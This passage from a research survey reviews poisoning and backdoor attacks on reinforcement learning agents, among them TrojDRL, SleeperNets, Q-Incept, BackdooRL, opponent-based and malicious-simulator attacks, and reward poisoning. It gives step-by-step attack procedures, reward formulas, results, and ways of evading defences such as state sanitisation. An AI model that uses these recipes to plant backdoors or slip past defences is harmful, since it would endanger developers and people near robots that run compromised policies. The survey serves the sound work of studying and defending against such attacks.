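*Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) removed those two restrictions by using ideas from differential privacy, the study of how to train on personal data without revealing whether any one person's record was included. The usual method adds random noise to each training step, so that changing a few records hardly changes the probability of ending up with any given policy. This also makes it hard to poison the policy by tampering with a few records.

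If J is the expected score of an agent trained in this way on clean data, and scores lie between 0 and b, then after r changes to the data the expected score is at least

e^(−ε) × (J − bδ)

Here ε and δ are the privacy parameters for r changes, and ε is not the corrupted share. Both parameters decrease with more noise and increase with r. For J = 80, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guaranteed score is about 48.

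According to Liu and colleagues, the method guarantees at least half of the clean performance with up to 7% of the training data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for the voting method. It also certifies individual actions against attacks five times as large. The performance guarantee is relative to an agent trained with noise, which may perform worse than one trained normally. It also applies to the average over the random noise, so a single training run could fall below it.

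The method can count either altered trajectories or altered records. The choice matters for attacks like that of Gong and colleagues, who changed 10% of the records at random. With trajectories of up to 1,000 steps, this alters nearly every trajectory, so a certificate that counts trajectories offers no protection. A guaranteed score doesn't rule out a backdoor either, because it applies to an environment without the trigger. A certificate for a single action can cover a triggered state, but only if the defender knows the trigger and can compute the certificate for that state.

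## 2020 to 2026: backdoors planted during training

An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with training while the agent is still gathering its own experience, so no poisoned dataset has to be published. The attacker wants the agent to do what they chose when a trigger appears, and otherwise to perform as well as an unattacked agent.

Planting a backdoor can take very little poison. A good trigger rarely occurs naturally, so the agent learns nearly everything about triggered states from the attacker. In the earlier example of a poisoned log, an attacker who controlled 1% of the records could falsify every record of a headline that made up 1% of the log. A backdoor attacker gets similar control by choosing a rare trigger.

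Regret bounds don't rule out backdoors. They limit how much reward a learner loses in the true environment, where the trigger is absent and an agent with a perfect backdoor loses nothing.

### A patch in the corner of the screen

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, planted some of the first backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks choose the actions. Their agents learned to play six Atari video games from images, and the trigger was a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in the top left corner. At regular intervals during training, the attacker does the following:

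1. The attacker adds the patch to the image before the agent sees it.
2. In half of these cases the attacker makes the agent take the target action, and in the other half some other action.
3. The attacker replaces the reward with +1 after the target action and −1 after any other.

The penalty matters because the learning algorithm compares each action with the average result in the same state. If every action earned +1 when the patch was present, the agent would learn to expect a reward whenever the patch appeared, but not which action to take. Kiourti and colleagues used this effect in a second version of the attack, which rewards random actions so that the patch makes the agent act at random.

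In the targeted version, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training images (0.025%) made the agents take the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In Breakout, the player keeps a ball in the air with a paddle. With the patch on screen, a backdoored agent lost a life after 24 steps on average, while a normal agent lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 steps and the normal one 613, a small difference given how much the results varied.

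An attacker who has only tampered with the environment can't choose the agent's actions, so they skip step 2 and reward or penalise whichever action the agent takes. This worked almost as well in Breakout, where the agent lost a life after 26 steps.

### Rewards that depend on what follows

TrojDRL's attack can fail because it sets fixed rewards for the triggered step without accounting for what happens afterwards. Suppose an attacker wants the news site to show gossip to any curious reader whose profile carries a rare tag, and so records a reward of +1 for showing these readers gossip and −1 for showing them a story. Because the tag is rare, later pages keep their usual values of 4 for a curious reader and 1 for a bored one. With γ = 0.9, gossip is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 because it leaves the reader bored, while a story is worth −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6 because it leaves the reader curious, so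 the site will keep showing stories to tagged readers.

Rewards of +1.4 and −1.4 would be enough here, but *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proved that no fixed reward size works in every MDP. For any reward c the attacker chooses, the paper constructs an MDP in which the attack fails. An agent that obeys the trigger earns c and nothing more, while one that disobeys loses c at once but survives and earns c at every later step. With γ = 0.9, those later rewards are worth 9c, so disobeying is worth 8c and obeying only c.

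Fixed rewards can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. An agent that has learned to obey the trigger gets a bonus each time it meets one, so it may start to prefer longer routes with more triggers. Suppose the bonus and the reward for reaching the goal are both c, and the trigger appears in a share β of steps. One extra step adds an expected bonus of βc, but delaying the goal's reward by a step reduces its value by (1 − γ)c. The detour therefore raises the agent's expected return if β is larger than 1 − γ, whatever the size of c.

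The remedy is to make the false reward depend on the agent's future returns. In a triggered state, the attacker records

(1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × (value of the next state)

To calculate the action's value, the learner adds the discounted value of the next state, which cancels the second term. This leaves exactly 1 for obeying and 0 for disobeying, whatever the consequences. For a tagged reader, the attacker records a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for gossip and 0 − 3.6 = −3.6 for a story.

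The attacker also has to correct the reward for the previous page. A site that follows the trigger now gets a value of only 1 from a tagged reader, compared with 4 from an ordinary curious reader, so it would learn to avoid whatever it did just before a tagged reader appeared. Adding 0.9 × (4 − 1) = 2.7 to the previous reward prevents this. With both changes, an optimal policy for the poisoned MDP always follows the trigger and is also optimal for the original task in every state without the trigger.

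A real attacker doesn't know these values in advance. After each episode ends, SleeperNets therefore adds up the rewards that followed each step and edits the record before the agent learns from it. The attacker needs control over the victim's training process, probably through a compromised server.

Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on six tasks, including driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading. They compared it with a version of TrojDRL that does not control the agent's actions and with a version of BadRL (2023), which poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. BadRL finds these states with a Q-network trained beforehand, which requires full access to the victim's environment.

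SleeperNets reached a 100% success rate on all six tasks, and without the trigger its agents scored at least 96.5% of what unpoisoned agents scored. TrojDRL's success rate ranged from 57.2% to 99.8%. It failed on both measures in a car-racing task, where the trigger worked only 73% of the time and agents scored about 27% of the normal amount without it. BadRL reached 99.3% in Breakout but 0.2% on a task where a car must change lanes near a motorway entrance, because few states in that task met BadRL's threshold for harm and it therefore poisoned almost nothing.

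The return-dependent term mattered more in some tasks than in others. Without it, SleeperNets' success fell from 100% to about 22% in car racing but stayed at 100% in Breakout. A wrong move in Breakout often doesn't reduce the agent's return, so the term has little to cancel.

### Staying within the natural range of rewards

Some backdoor attacks use rewards that the environment could never produce. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where the agent's rewards lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Similarly, a reward of −3.6 is impossible when the reward only records whether a reader clicked. A developer could catch these attacks by flagging every impossible reward. Many training programs also clip rewards to a fixed range, which removes most of the attack's effect even if no one checks for it.

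If the attacker must stay within the range, the best it can do for a tagged reader is to record 1 for gossip and 0 for a story. Gossip is then worth 1.9 and a story 3.6, so the attack fails. Forcing the site to show gossip more often doesn't help, because the site only gets more evidence that gossip bores readers.

*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) solved this problem by also falsifying the action. Its attack, Q-Incept, takes a record in which the site showed a story to a curious reader, adds the tag, and changes the action to gossip. Because the reader stayed curious, gossip now appears to be worth 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, while a story shown to a tagged reader is worth at most 3.6. The site learns, wrongly, that gossip keeps tagged readers curious, and the error is revealed only after deployment.

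The full attack works as follows:

1. The attacker trains its own Q-network on the agent's genuine experience, to estimate how good each recorded action was.
2. After each episode, it picks a small share of the steps, favouring those with unusually good or bad actions, and adds the trigger to them.
3. If the action was good, the attacker replaces it with the target action and sets the reward to the highest value seen so far.
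4. If the action was bad and was not the target action, the attacker leaves it in the record with the lowest reward seen so far.

The attacker also adjusts the reward before each poisoned step, as in SleeperNets, but only within the allowed range. Rathbun and colleagues proved that an ideal version, which always knows the best action, achieves both of the attacker's aims in any MDP, but the practical version relies on estimates.

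In the experiments, every attack's false rewards had to stay within the range of the genuine ones. The table shows how often the agents responded to the trigger as the attacker intended, at the higher of two poisoning rates.

| Task | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
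| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge (changing lanes) | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

When Rathbun and colleagues left out the false actions on CAGE-2, Q-Incept's success fell below 5%, so the false actions account for most of the improvement there. Highway Merge was hard to attack even with a tenth of the steps poisoned. All its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for not taking the target action, and a crash ends the episode, so taking that action can lose the agent a lot of reward. This suggests that developers could make backdoors harder to plant through their choice of rewards and of when an episode ends.

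An attacker who can change only the rewards can use a rare natural state as the trigger. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) did this with simulated robots in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*. For the one-legged Hopper, the trigger was a head angle between 3° and 4°, and the target action made the robot fall.

The attacker looks for the smallest reward changes that make the target action best in states with the trigger and the normal action best elsewhere. Ma and colleagues had solved a similar problem for logged data with exact equations. Here the attacker knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm, so it trains two networks to estimate the Q-values and the necessary changes. The robots' performance fell by 2.18% for Hopper and 4.59% for the two-legged Walker2D without the trigger, and by as much as 82.31% and 71.27% with it. The attacker risks a natural trigger appearing by chance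 while the developer is testing the agent.

### Looking for the trigger

Defenders first tried methods designed for image classifiers, with mixed results. Kiourti and colleagues tested activation clustering by sorting the network's internal activity into two groups. It failed in Breakout, where triggered images made up only 0.025% of the training data. Even when they made up 10% of the sample, the method put them in the same group as some of the clean ones. The network already chose the target action for two different reasons in normal play, and the two groups reflected those. The triggered images stood out when the researchers used three groups, but a defender wouldn't know to use three.

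Neural Cleanse did better, reconstructing something close to the original patch when the backdoor had a single target action. It failed against the version with random actions because it searches for a pattern that always leads to the same output.

State sanitisation, a method from 2022, removes the trigger from the image instead of looking for it in the network. The defender collects clean images, works out their main patterns, and rebuilds every new image from those patterns before the agent sees it. A patch absent from the clean images should then disappear. In Rathbun and colleagues' tests on Q\*bert, this cut the success rate of the Q-Incept attack to 18%, and the agent still played well.

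However, the method doesn't remove the patch completely and can leave a large trace of it in the image. An attacker who expects this defence can run the same procedure, see what the trace looks like, and train the agent to respond to it. After deployment, the attacker shows the agent the original patch, which the defence turns into the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues found no setting of the defence that stopped this attack without ruining the agent's play.

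*Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) looks for backdoors in the network's internal activity. Even a trigger that is hard to notice in the image must affect that activity if it changes the agent's action. But a defender needs to know what normal activity looks like to recognise abnormal activity, so this approach, like state sanitisation, depends on data that the attacker hasn't touched.

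### When an opponent's moves are the trigger

All the attacks so far rely on a signal in the agent's observations, which the attacker usually has to insert. This is difficult without access to the agent's camera or sensors. In a game or in traffic, though, anyone can influence what an agent sees by moving in front of it. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) used an opponent's behaviour as the trigger.

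The victim in this case is someone who downloads a trained agent or pays a developer to train one. The attacker is the developer, who controls the entire training process and wants the agent to try to win against ordinary opponents but lose once an opponent has made the trigger moves.

A single bad action is rarely enough to lose a game, so the agent has to keep playing badly after the trigger has ended. Wang and colleagues therefore used an LSTM, a type of network with a memory of earlier steps. Since that memory fades, the agent should lose quickly. They built it as follows:

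1. The attacker trains one policy to win and another to lose. The losing policy learns from the game's rewards with their sign reversed, plus a penalty for every step the game lasts.
2. It writes a simple program that follows the winning policy until the opponent makes the trigger moves, and the losing policy after that.
3. It records many games between this program and an opponent that sometimes makes the trigger moves.
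4. It trains the LSTM to imitate the program's actions in these games.

The program would work as a backdoor, but anyone who read its code would find the switch. The LSTM trained to imitate the program has only network weights, so no line of code reveals the switch. The recordings also leave out the variable that records whether the trigger has occurred, so the LSTM has to learn to recognise the trigger from the opponent's movements.

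The losing policy lost 12% to 51% sooner than an agent that did nothing. In a race between two four-legged "ants", for example, an idle agent blocks its opponent's path, while the losing policy learns to get out of the way.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack in four games between simulated bodies. In the two races, each agent tries to reach its own finish line first. In You Shall Not Pass, one agent tries to run past the other, and in Sumo each tries to make the other fall. The opponent triggered the backdoor by standing still briefly.

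| Game | Victim's wins, no trigger | Victim's wins, trigger | Victim's losses, no trigger | Victim's losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between ants | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race between humanoids | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but the opponent did not always win more often. In the race between humanoids, which had the largest drop, the victim also lost much less often, because 69% of the games ended in a tie. That result would satisfy an attacker only if the goal was to stop the victim from winning, rather than to win.

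A longer trigger was more effective. In the race between ants, the victim won 40.9% of games after a five-step trigger and 5.0% after a 100-step trigger. But an opponent that stands still for 100 steps is easier for a person to notice.

As a defence, Wang and colleagues trained the victim agent for another 1,000 normal games against ordinary opponents. When the trigger was present, the victim's win rate rose from 23.8% to 39.0% in the race between ants and from 10.9% to 22.5% in Sumo, but fell from 9.9% to 5.0% in the race between humanoids. Training for longer made no difference. Ordinary opponents seldom stand still, so the agent gets little practice in the situation where it goes wrong. The same problem limited retraining on clean records in offline learning.

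A defence called PolicyCleanse searches for the trigger by training an opponent to find moves after which the suspect agent's rewards drop sharply. The defender only has to play against the agent and doesn't need clean training data. But a sharp drop doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because the search could also find weaknesses that ordinary agents have. In earlier work, on which Wang and colleagues based their losing policy, opponents learned to beat ordinary agents by exploiting such weaknesses.

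### Supplying only the opponent

The developer in BackdooRL controls everything about the victim's training, while the attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) controls almost nothing. Developers often train agents against opponents that other people have published, and the attacker supplies one of these opponents. The attacker can't see or change the victim's rewards, observations or network, and the opponent makes only legal moves.

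The opponent rewards the victim by losing to it. During training, it does the following:

1. Most of the time it plays to win, like any other opponent.
2. Occasionally it makes the trigger moves, which in the experiments meant doing nothing for four steps.
3. It then watches the victim. A separate network, trained in advance, infers the victim's actions from what the opponent can see, with an accuracy above 99.5%.
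4. If the victim responds with the moves the attacker wants, the opponent starts to lose on purpose. In Pong it avoids the ball, and in Boxing it moves its head into the victim's fist. Once the victim has gained a set amount, the opponent goes back to playing properly.

The victim learns to respond to the trigger in this way because doing so leads to more points during training, but the same response does not bring that benefit against later opponents. Checking the rewards, which can protect a bandit learner, would not help here because every reward is genuine.

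Liu and colleagues tested the attack on three Atari games, with two learning algorithms and two types of network. They set the probability of starting the trigger to 3%. The victim responded as planned in 31% to 91% of cases, depending on the setting. LSTMs were more vulnerable than networks that see only the last ten frames, presumably because the reward for obeying comes some time after the trigger. In Boxing, the LSTM with the highest attack success rate scored 82.6 against an opponent that never used the trigger, and 13.1 against one that spent 30% of its steps on it. BackdooRL, which controls the victim's whole policy, had a success rate of 93.6% in the same setting, only slightly higher than the 91.3% for this attack.

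The attack may be easier to notice than Liu and colleagues suggest. They report that the victim's training looks normal, but in one set of Pong experiments its score without the trigger fell from 18.9 to 15.3 with a trigger probability of 3%, and to 12.2 with 5%. A developer who knew the usual scores for Pong agents might ask why this one was worse. The opponent also needs code outside its network to track its score and switch between ways of playing, and someone who inspected the opponent could find that code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave hiding the code to future work.

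Training against a variety of opponents didn't remove the vulnerability. In one game, 128,000 steps of further training against normal players reduced the attack's success rate only from 83.2% to 69.5%. The same method works on a cooperating partner. The attacker plays well if the victim obeys the trigger and sabotages the team otherwise.

### A simulator that punishes disobedience

Robots often learn in simulators because mistakes there do little harm. Many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, while the developer's own program computes the reward. A malicious simulator of this kind can't see or change the rewards. All the earlier attacks on observations need to change rewards, so none would work here.

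Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, found an attack that does, which they call Daze. It relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad idea in almost any task:

1. Now and then, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it returns.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, or something close to it, the simulator discards the action and returns the same state without the trigger. The agent carries on as if nothing had happened.
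3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. The further the agent's action was from the target, the longer this lasts. The states in this period carry a second signal, so that the agent doesn't confuse them with normal ones.

The agent therefore loses no reward during training when it obeys the trigger, but when it disobeys, it loses whatever reward the random actions give up. On the news site, a curious reader with the tag has a value of 4 if the site picks gossip, because the simulator discards that choice and the site then shows a story as usual. The value is only about 1.9 if the site picks a story and the simulator chooses the next three headlines at random. The site's program calculates both values from simulated clicks, so the attacker doesn't need to know what a click is worth.

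Rathbun and colleagues proved that an optimal policy for the poisoned simulator always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger is present and is optimal for the original task otherwise. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of an optimal policy. This assumption fails for bored readers on the news site, who click on every headline with the same probability and stay bored. Random headlines do as well as any others with these readers, so the agent gains nothing by taking the attacker's action. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this seldom matters in practice, because the attack still works if the agent may later reach a state where random actions reduce its reward.

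The Daze experiments used three standard robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with the trigger in 1% of steps. The target action pushed every joint to one extreme, which made the robots fall or stop. An attack counted as successful if every part of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target, on a scale from −1 to 1. The other two attacks could read and change the rewards.

| Result | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reacher (robot arm) |
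|---|---|---|---|
| Success of Daze | 92.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Success of TrojDRL, adapted | 20.3% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| Success of SleeperNets, adapted | 3.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Score without the trigger, after Daze | 1,628 | 2,322 | −5.1 |
| Score without the trigger, clean training | 1,736 | 2,085 | −5.4 |

The comparison favours Daze somewhat, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were designed for agents that choose from a short list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both to joints that can move by any amount. A better adaptation might improve their results. On four Atari games, which required no adaptation, SleeperNets succeeded in 100% of cases and Daze in 97.6% to 99.9%. More importantly, Daze does about as well without access to the rewards.

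The backdoors also worked on physical robots after training in simulation. Rathbun and colleagues trained two agents on images from simulated depth cameras, then ran them on real robots. A small wheeled robot normally waited for another robot at a crossing, but with the trigger in view it accelerated and crashed. A larger robot normally carried a ball to a table, but when triggered it turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. In simulation, these backdoors had success rates of 92.3% and 93.2%. The evidence from the real robots is limited to demonstrations, with speed measurements from one run with the trigger and one without. As far as Rathbun and colleagues know, nobody had triggered a backdoor in a reinforcement learner on a physical robot before. Attackers can also plant backdoors in robots that learn from demonstrations.

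State sanitisation is little use against Daze, even if the attacker doesn't try to evade it, because the defender needs clean observations for comparison and a malicious simulator doesn't reliably provide them. BIRD, another defence that tries to detect and remove backdoors of any kind, has the same problem. A developer could collect clean observations from a real robot, but avoiding that expense is one of the main reasons for using a simulator.

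The tampering may be hard to spot because developers often vary a simulator's appearance and disturb the agent's actions at random to prepare the agent for the real world, and Daze's changes look similar. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the developer can read, but warn that an inspection could miss the attack.

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes two backdoor attacks that reading the simulator's code would miss. One works through a single component of the system, and the other takes place when someone packages the trained model for distribution. The second evaded two recent defences. Because it happens after training, clean rewards, opponents and simulators don't protect against it.

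## 2021 to 2025: attacks without knowledge of the environment or the algorithm

On the news site, an attacker can make the learner show gossip to curious readers by cutting the reward for stories by just over 0.26, but calculating that number requires knowing how often readers click on each headline and which headlines bore them. The 2020 attacks by Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues need such information for every state, and the Fast Adaptive Attack of Zhang and colleagues also requires access to the learner's Q-table. A seller who posts fake purchases to promote a product usually knows neither the market nor the platform's ranking algorithm. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) concede that earlier work may have overstated the threat. They prove that an attacker can start without this knowledge and collect it from the victims.

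### Using the first victims as scouts

Their attack, U2, assumes that many learners tackle the same task one after another, like personal assistants that each adapt to a different user. The attacker sees every learner's states, actions and genuine rewards, and can replace the rewards:

1. For the first few learners, the attacker replaces every reward with a coin flip, 0 or 1, whatever the learner does.
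2. The attacker records the genuine rewards and transitions, and works out a range of plausible values for each.
3. Once the ranges are narrow enough, the attacker turns to the remaining learners and cuts the rewards for non-target actions. The cuts are large enough to make the target policy best in every environment that fits the ranges.

The coin flips make all actions equally good, so the learner never finds one that is clearly best. A good learner would have to notice if one action had a slightly higher reward than the others, which requires trying all of them often. A learner that reliably gets within α of the best policy therefore tries each action at least on the order of 1/α² times, ignoring logarithms, so a better learner collects more data for the attacker.

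An attacker who is uncertain about these values has to make larger cuts. Suppose the attacker can estimate from the records only that, for a curious reader, gossip is worth between 1.3 and 1.5 and one story followed by gossip is worth between 1.56 and 1.76. If the attacker knew the true values, 1.4 and 1.66, cutting the reward for stories by just over 0.26 would be enough. Without them, the attacker has to allow for the worst case, in which gossip is worth 1.3 and a story followed by gossip is worth 1.76, and cut the reward by just over 0.46.

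The attacker decides in advance how much larger than necessary the cuts may be, and this excess is called m. Rakhsha and colleagues count as cost the average change per step plus a penalty λ for each step on which a learner departs from the target policy. With L learners, k₀ of them used as scouts, the cost is at most

(k₀/L) × (cost of a coin-flip step) + (largest necessary cut + λ + m) × (share of steps on which later learners depart from the target)

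The bound for a fully informed attacker is the second term without m. The first term shrinks as the number of learners grows, because k₀ grows only like log L, and the second shrinks as each learner trains for longer. The average cost therefore approaches zero, as it does for the informed attacker.

It may approach zero very slowly. For 1,000 learners, ten states, two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, m = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the rule for ending the first phase requires over a billion records of every action in every state. Halving m roughly quadruples that number. The case for U2 rests on proofs, which also assume that learners keep visiting every state whatever policy they follow.

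### Choosing which updates to poison

An attacker cannot list every state when the learner is a deep network that takes images or sensor readings as input. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, attacked deep policy-gradient learners, which repeatedly collect a batch of steps and then update their policy. The attacker may alter only some of the batches, each by a limited amount, and so must choose which ones to alter.

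Sun and colleagues define the *stability radius* of an update as the smallest change to the batch that shifts the new policy by more than a set amount in some state. An update with a small radius is easy to poison. Their attack, VA2C-P, looks for such updates as follows:

1. The attacker keeps an imitation of the learner's network, and trains a second network on the genuine rewards to estimate how valuable each state is.
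2. For each new batch, the attacker uses these estimates to find a permitted change that pushes the policy towards bad actions.
3. The attacker updates the imitation once with the clean batch and once with the poisoned one, then measures how far apart the two new policies are.
4. The learner receives the poisoned batch only if this difference ranks high among those seen so far. If the attacker can poison 20 of the next 100 batches, it has to be in the top 20%.

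Sun and colleagues describe one version as black-box because the attacker can't see the learner's network. But the attacker must still know which algorithm the learner uses, since step 3 simulates its updates. The attacker must also get the whole batch before the learner trains on it, which rules out learners that update after every environment step.

In tests with four algorithms and five simulated tasks, choosing the batches in this way nearly always did more damage than making equally careful changes at random times. Purely random changes often had little effect and sometimes helped the learner. The black-box version also worked, though less well than the version that could read the network.

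### Relying on the learner to learn

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) poisoned rewards without modeling the environment or imitating the learner. Their attacker changes rewards by a fixed rule, so the agent in effect trains in a different MDP, which they call an adversarial MDP. They assume only that the learner is efficient, meaning that in a fixed environment it almost always finds a near-optimal policy and takes near-optimal actions on most steps while learning.

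As in the oracle attack on bandits, the attacker changes the reward only for actions that are bad in the false environment, so the number of altered steps stays small. Suppose an efficient learner takes such actions on 1% of steps and has a 1% chance of failing to learn at all. With a short list of possible actions, the attacker then alters at most about 2% of steps on average. (Xu and colleagues count altered steps here, whatever the size of each change.)

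Unlike in the oracle attack, the attacker doesn't know which actions are good, and so starts from a randomly generated policy. In the *action evasion* attack, the attacker subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent does what the random policy would do, so the agent learns to avoid one arbitrary action in each state. In a maze with a single way out, the agent will probably need the forbidden direction at some crossroads. In an open field, avoiding one direction only causes a detour, so Xu and colleagues propose a second attack, *action inducing*, which penalises every action except the random policy's and so teaches the agent to follow that policy.

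The table shows results for Hopper, the one-legged robot, with two standard deep learning algorithms, SAC and TD3. Each number is the best score the agent reached during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502.

| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, changes at random times | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
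| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |
| TD3, changes at random times | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |

Under action evasion, both learners withstood changes to 0.1% of steps but had collapsed by the time 2% were altered. The attack changed the reward by 25 at each altered step, a large amount given that an agent's average reward per step in Hopper lies between 0 and about 4. Clipping rewards or checking for impossible values would probably stop this attack. Smaller changes may not work, since they had little effect in the simpler tasks where Xu and colleagues varied the size.

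Xu and colleagues tested six algorithms, including PPO and two versions of DQN, on eight tasks. The attacks usually lowered the scores but failed in some cases, such as against a DQN agent learning to land a spacecraft. They suspect that their assumption about efficient learning doesn't hold there.

They also tried flipping the sign of every reward, which in theory makes the worst policy the best. The attacker has to alter every step, though, and so reaches a 1% limit almost at once. SAC scored 3,521 on Hopper under this attack, slightly more than without it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues had used sign flipping to test the neural-network version of their robust policy gradient method, so its good results there may be weak evidence of how it would fare against a better attack.

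### Choosing the policy as well

The action evasion and action inducing attacks only make the agent bad at its task. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the attacker choose the policy. At each step, the attacker subtracts

Δ × (distance between the agent's action and the target action)

from the reward. The distance runs from 0 to 1. If the agent picks from a short list of actions, it is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other.

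An earlier version, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023), measures an attack by the average distance from the target actions during training, the total change to the rewards, and the largest single change. The change for each action may not exceed Δ times its distance from the target. If an efficient learner's average distance from the optimal actions is at most δ, except with probability p, then under attack its average distance from the target actions is at most δ + p, and the total change over T steps is at most (δ + p) × Δ × T. Xu and Singh also proved that no other fixed rule within the same limit gives the target policy a larger lead over the next-best policy.

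All this requires a Δ large enough to make the target policy optimal. Similarly, subtracting the same amount from every rival arm of a bandit works only if that amount exceeds the largest gap between a rival arm's mean reward and the target arm's. An attacker who knows nothing about the environment can't calculate how large Δ must be.

The table gives results from the 2023 version. An "expert" target is the best policy that a good learner finds. An attacker might want one because it can contain unwanted behaviour that is harder to notice when the policy still scores well. The last column shows the range of average rewards per step that Xu and colleagues give for each task.

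| Task | Target policy | Distance, no attack | Distance, attack | Average change per step | Reward range per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | Random | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Acrobot | Expert | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | Random | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 1 |
| CartPole | Expert | 0.44 | 0.24 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Hopper | Random | 0.42 | 0.08 | 1.6 | 4 |
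| Hopper | Expert | 0.52 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Walker2d (two-legged robot) | Random | 0.31 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 5 |
| Walker2d | Expert | 0.54 | 0.30 | 9.0 | 5 |

The attack moved the agents towards the target in every case. For three of the four expert targets, the average change was larger than the range of average rewards, although Xu and Singh describe the budgets as limited.

The attacker doesn't always have to continue to the end of training. When Xu and Singh stopped the attack after it had used a fixed budget, the agents mostly kept to the target policy for a long time, because they rarely tried other actions and so saw little of their genuine rewards. A version that also raised the rewards for target actions did worse because it used up its budget early, after which every target action earned a genuine reward that contradicted the false ones. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack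 against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies reward poisoning in recorded datasets, again with an attacker who doesn't know the learning algorithm.

### Steering a learner through its partner

Some attackers control another agent in the victim's environment but can't change rewards or transitions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes this agent's policy during training so that the target policy becomes the victim's best response. The attack has no trigger, unlike the backdoor attacks that use an opponent. The attacker tries to keep the other agent as close as possible to its usual behaviour.

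Such an attack may not exist. In an example from Mohammadi and colleagues, the partner picks a or b, and the victim can pick a or b or do nothing. The victim earns 1 for matching the partner, 0 for a mismatch and r for doing nothing. By default, the partner always picks a, and the attacker wants the victim to do nothing. If the partner picks a with probability q, the victim earns q on average by picking a and 1 − q by picking b, so the better of the two earns at least 0.5. If r is 0.7, a partner that picks a and b with equal probability makes doing nothing the victim's best choice. If r is 0.4, nothing the partner does can make it the best choice. An attacker who could change rewards could instead raise r above 1.

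Mohammadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any attack of this kind exists. Their proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Testing a given partner policy is much easier, and in environments where the victim keeps returning to every state, it only requires comparing the target policy with its neighbours. Finding a partner policy that works is hard because, as in attacks on transitions, the attacker's changes also affect how often the victim visits each state. If the partner can't influence the transitions, the visit rates are fixed, and a linear program finds the largest lead that any partner could give the target policy. If that lead is smaller than the required margin, no attack exists.

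For the general case, Mohammadi and colleagues search in small steps. At each step, they hold the visit rates fixed, improve the partner's policy by changing each probability by at most 0.01, and then recompute the visit rates. The search requires a full model of the environment. One test used a warehouse where the victim orders stock and the attacker controls demand. When the attacker had less influence over the partner, the attack required more effort, and below some level of influence the search found no attack.

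A second method needs no such model. It alternately trains two neural networks, the partner and a simulated victim. The attacker still needs the victim's reward function and an environment to train in. Mohammadi and colleagues tested the trained partners on newly trained victims in two tasks where the agents can get in each other's way. When the training put enough weight on success, these partners brought the victims closer to the target policy than simple hand-written strategies did.

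### What the attackers still have to know

| Attack | Knowledge needed | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
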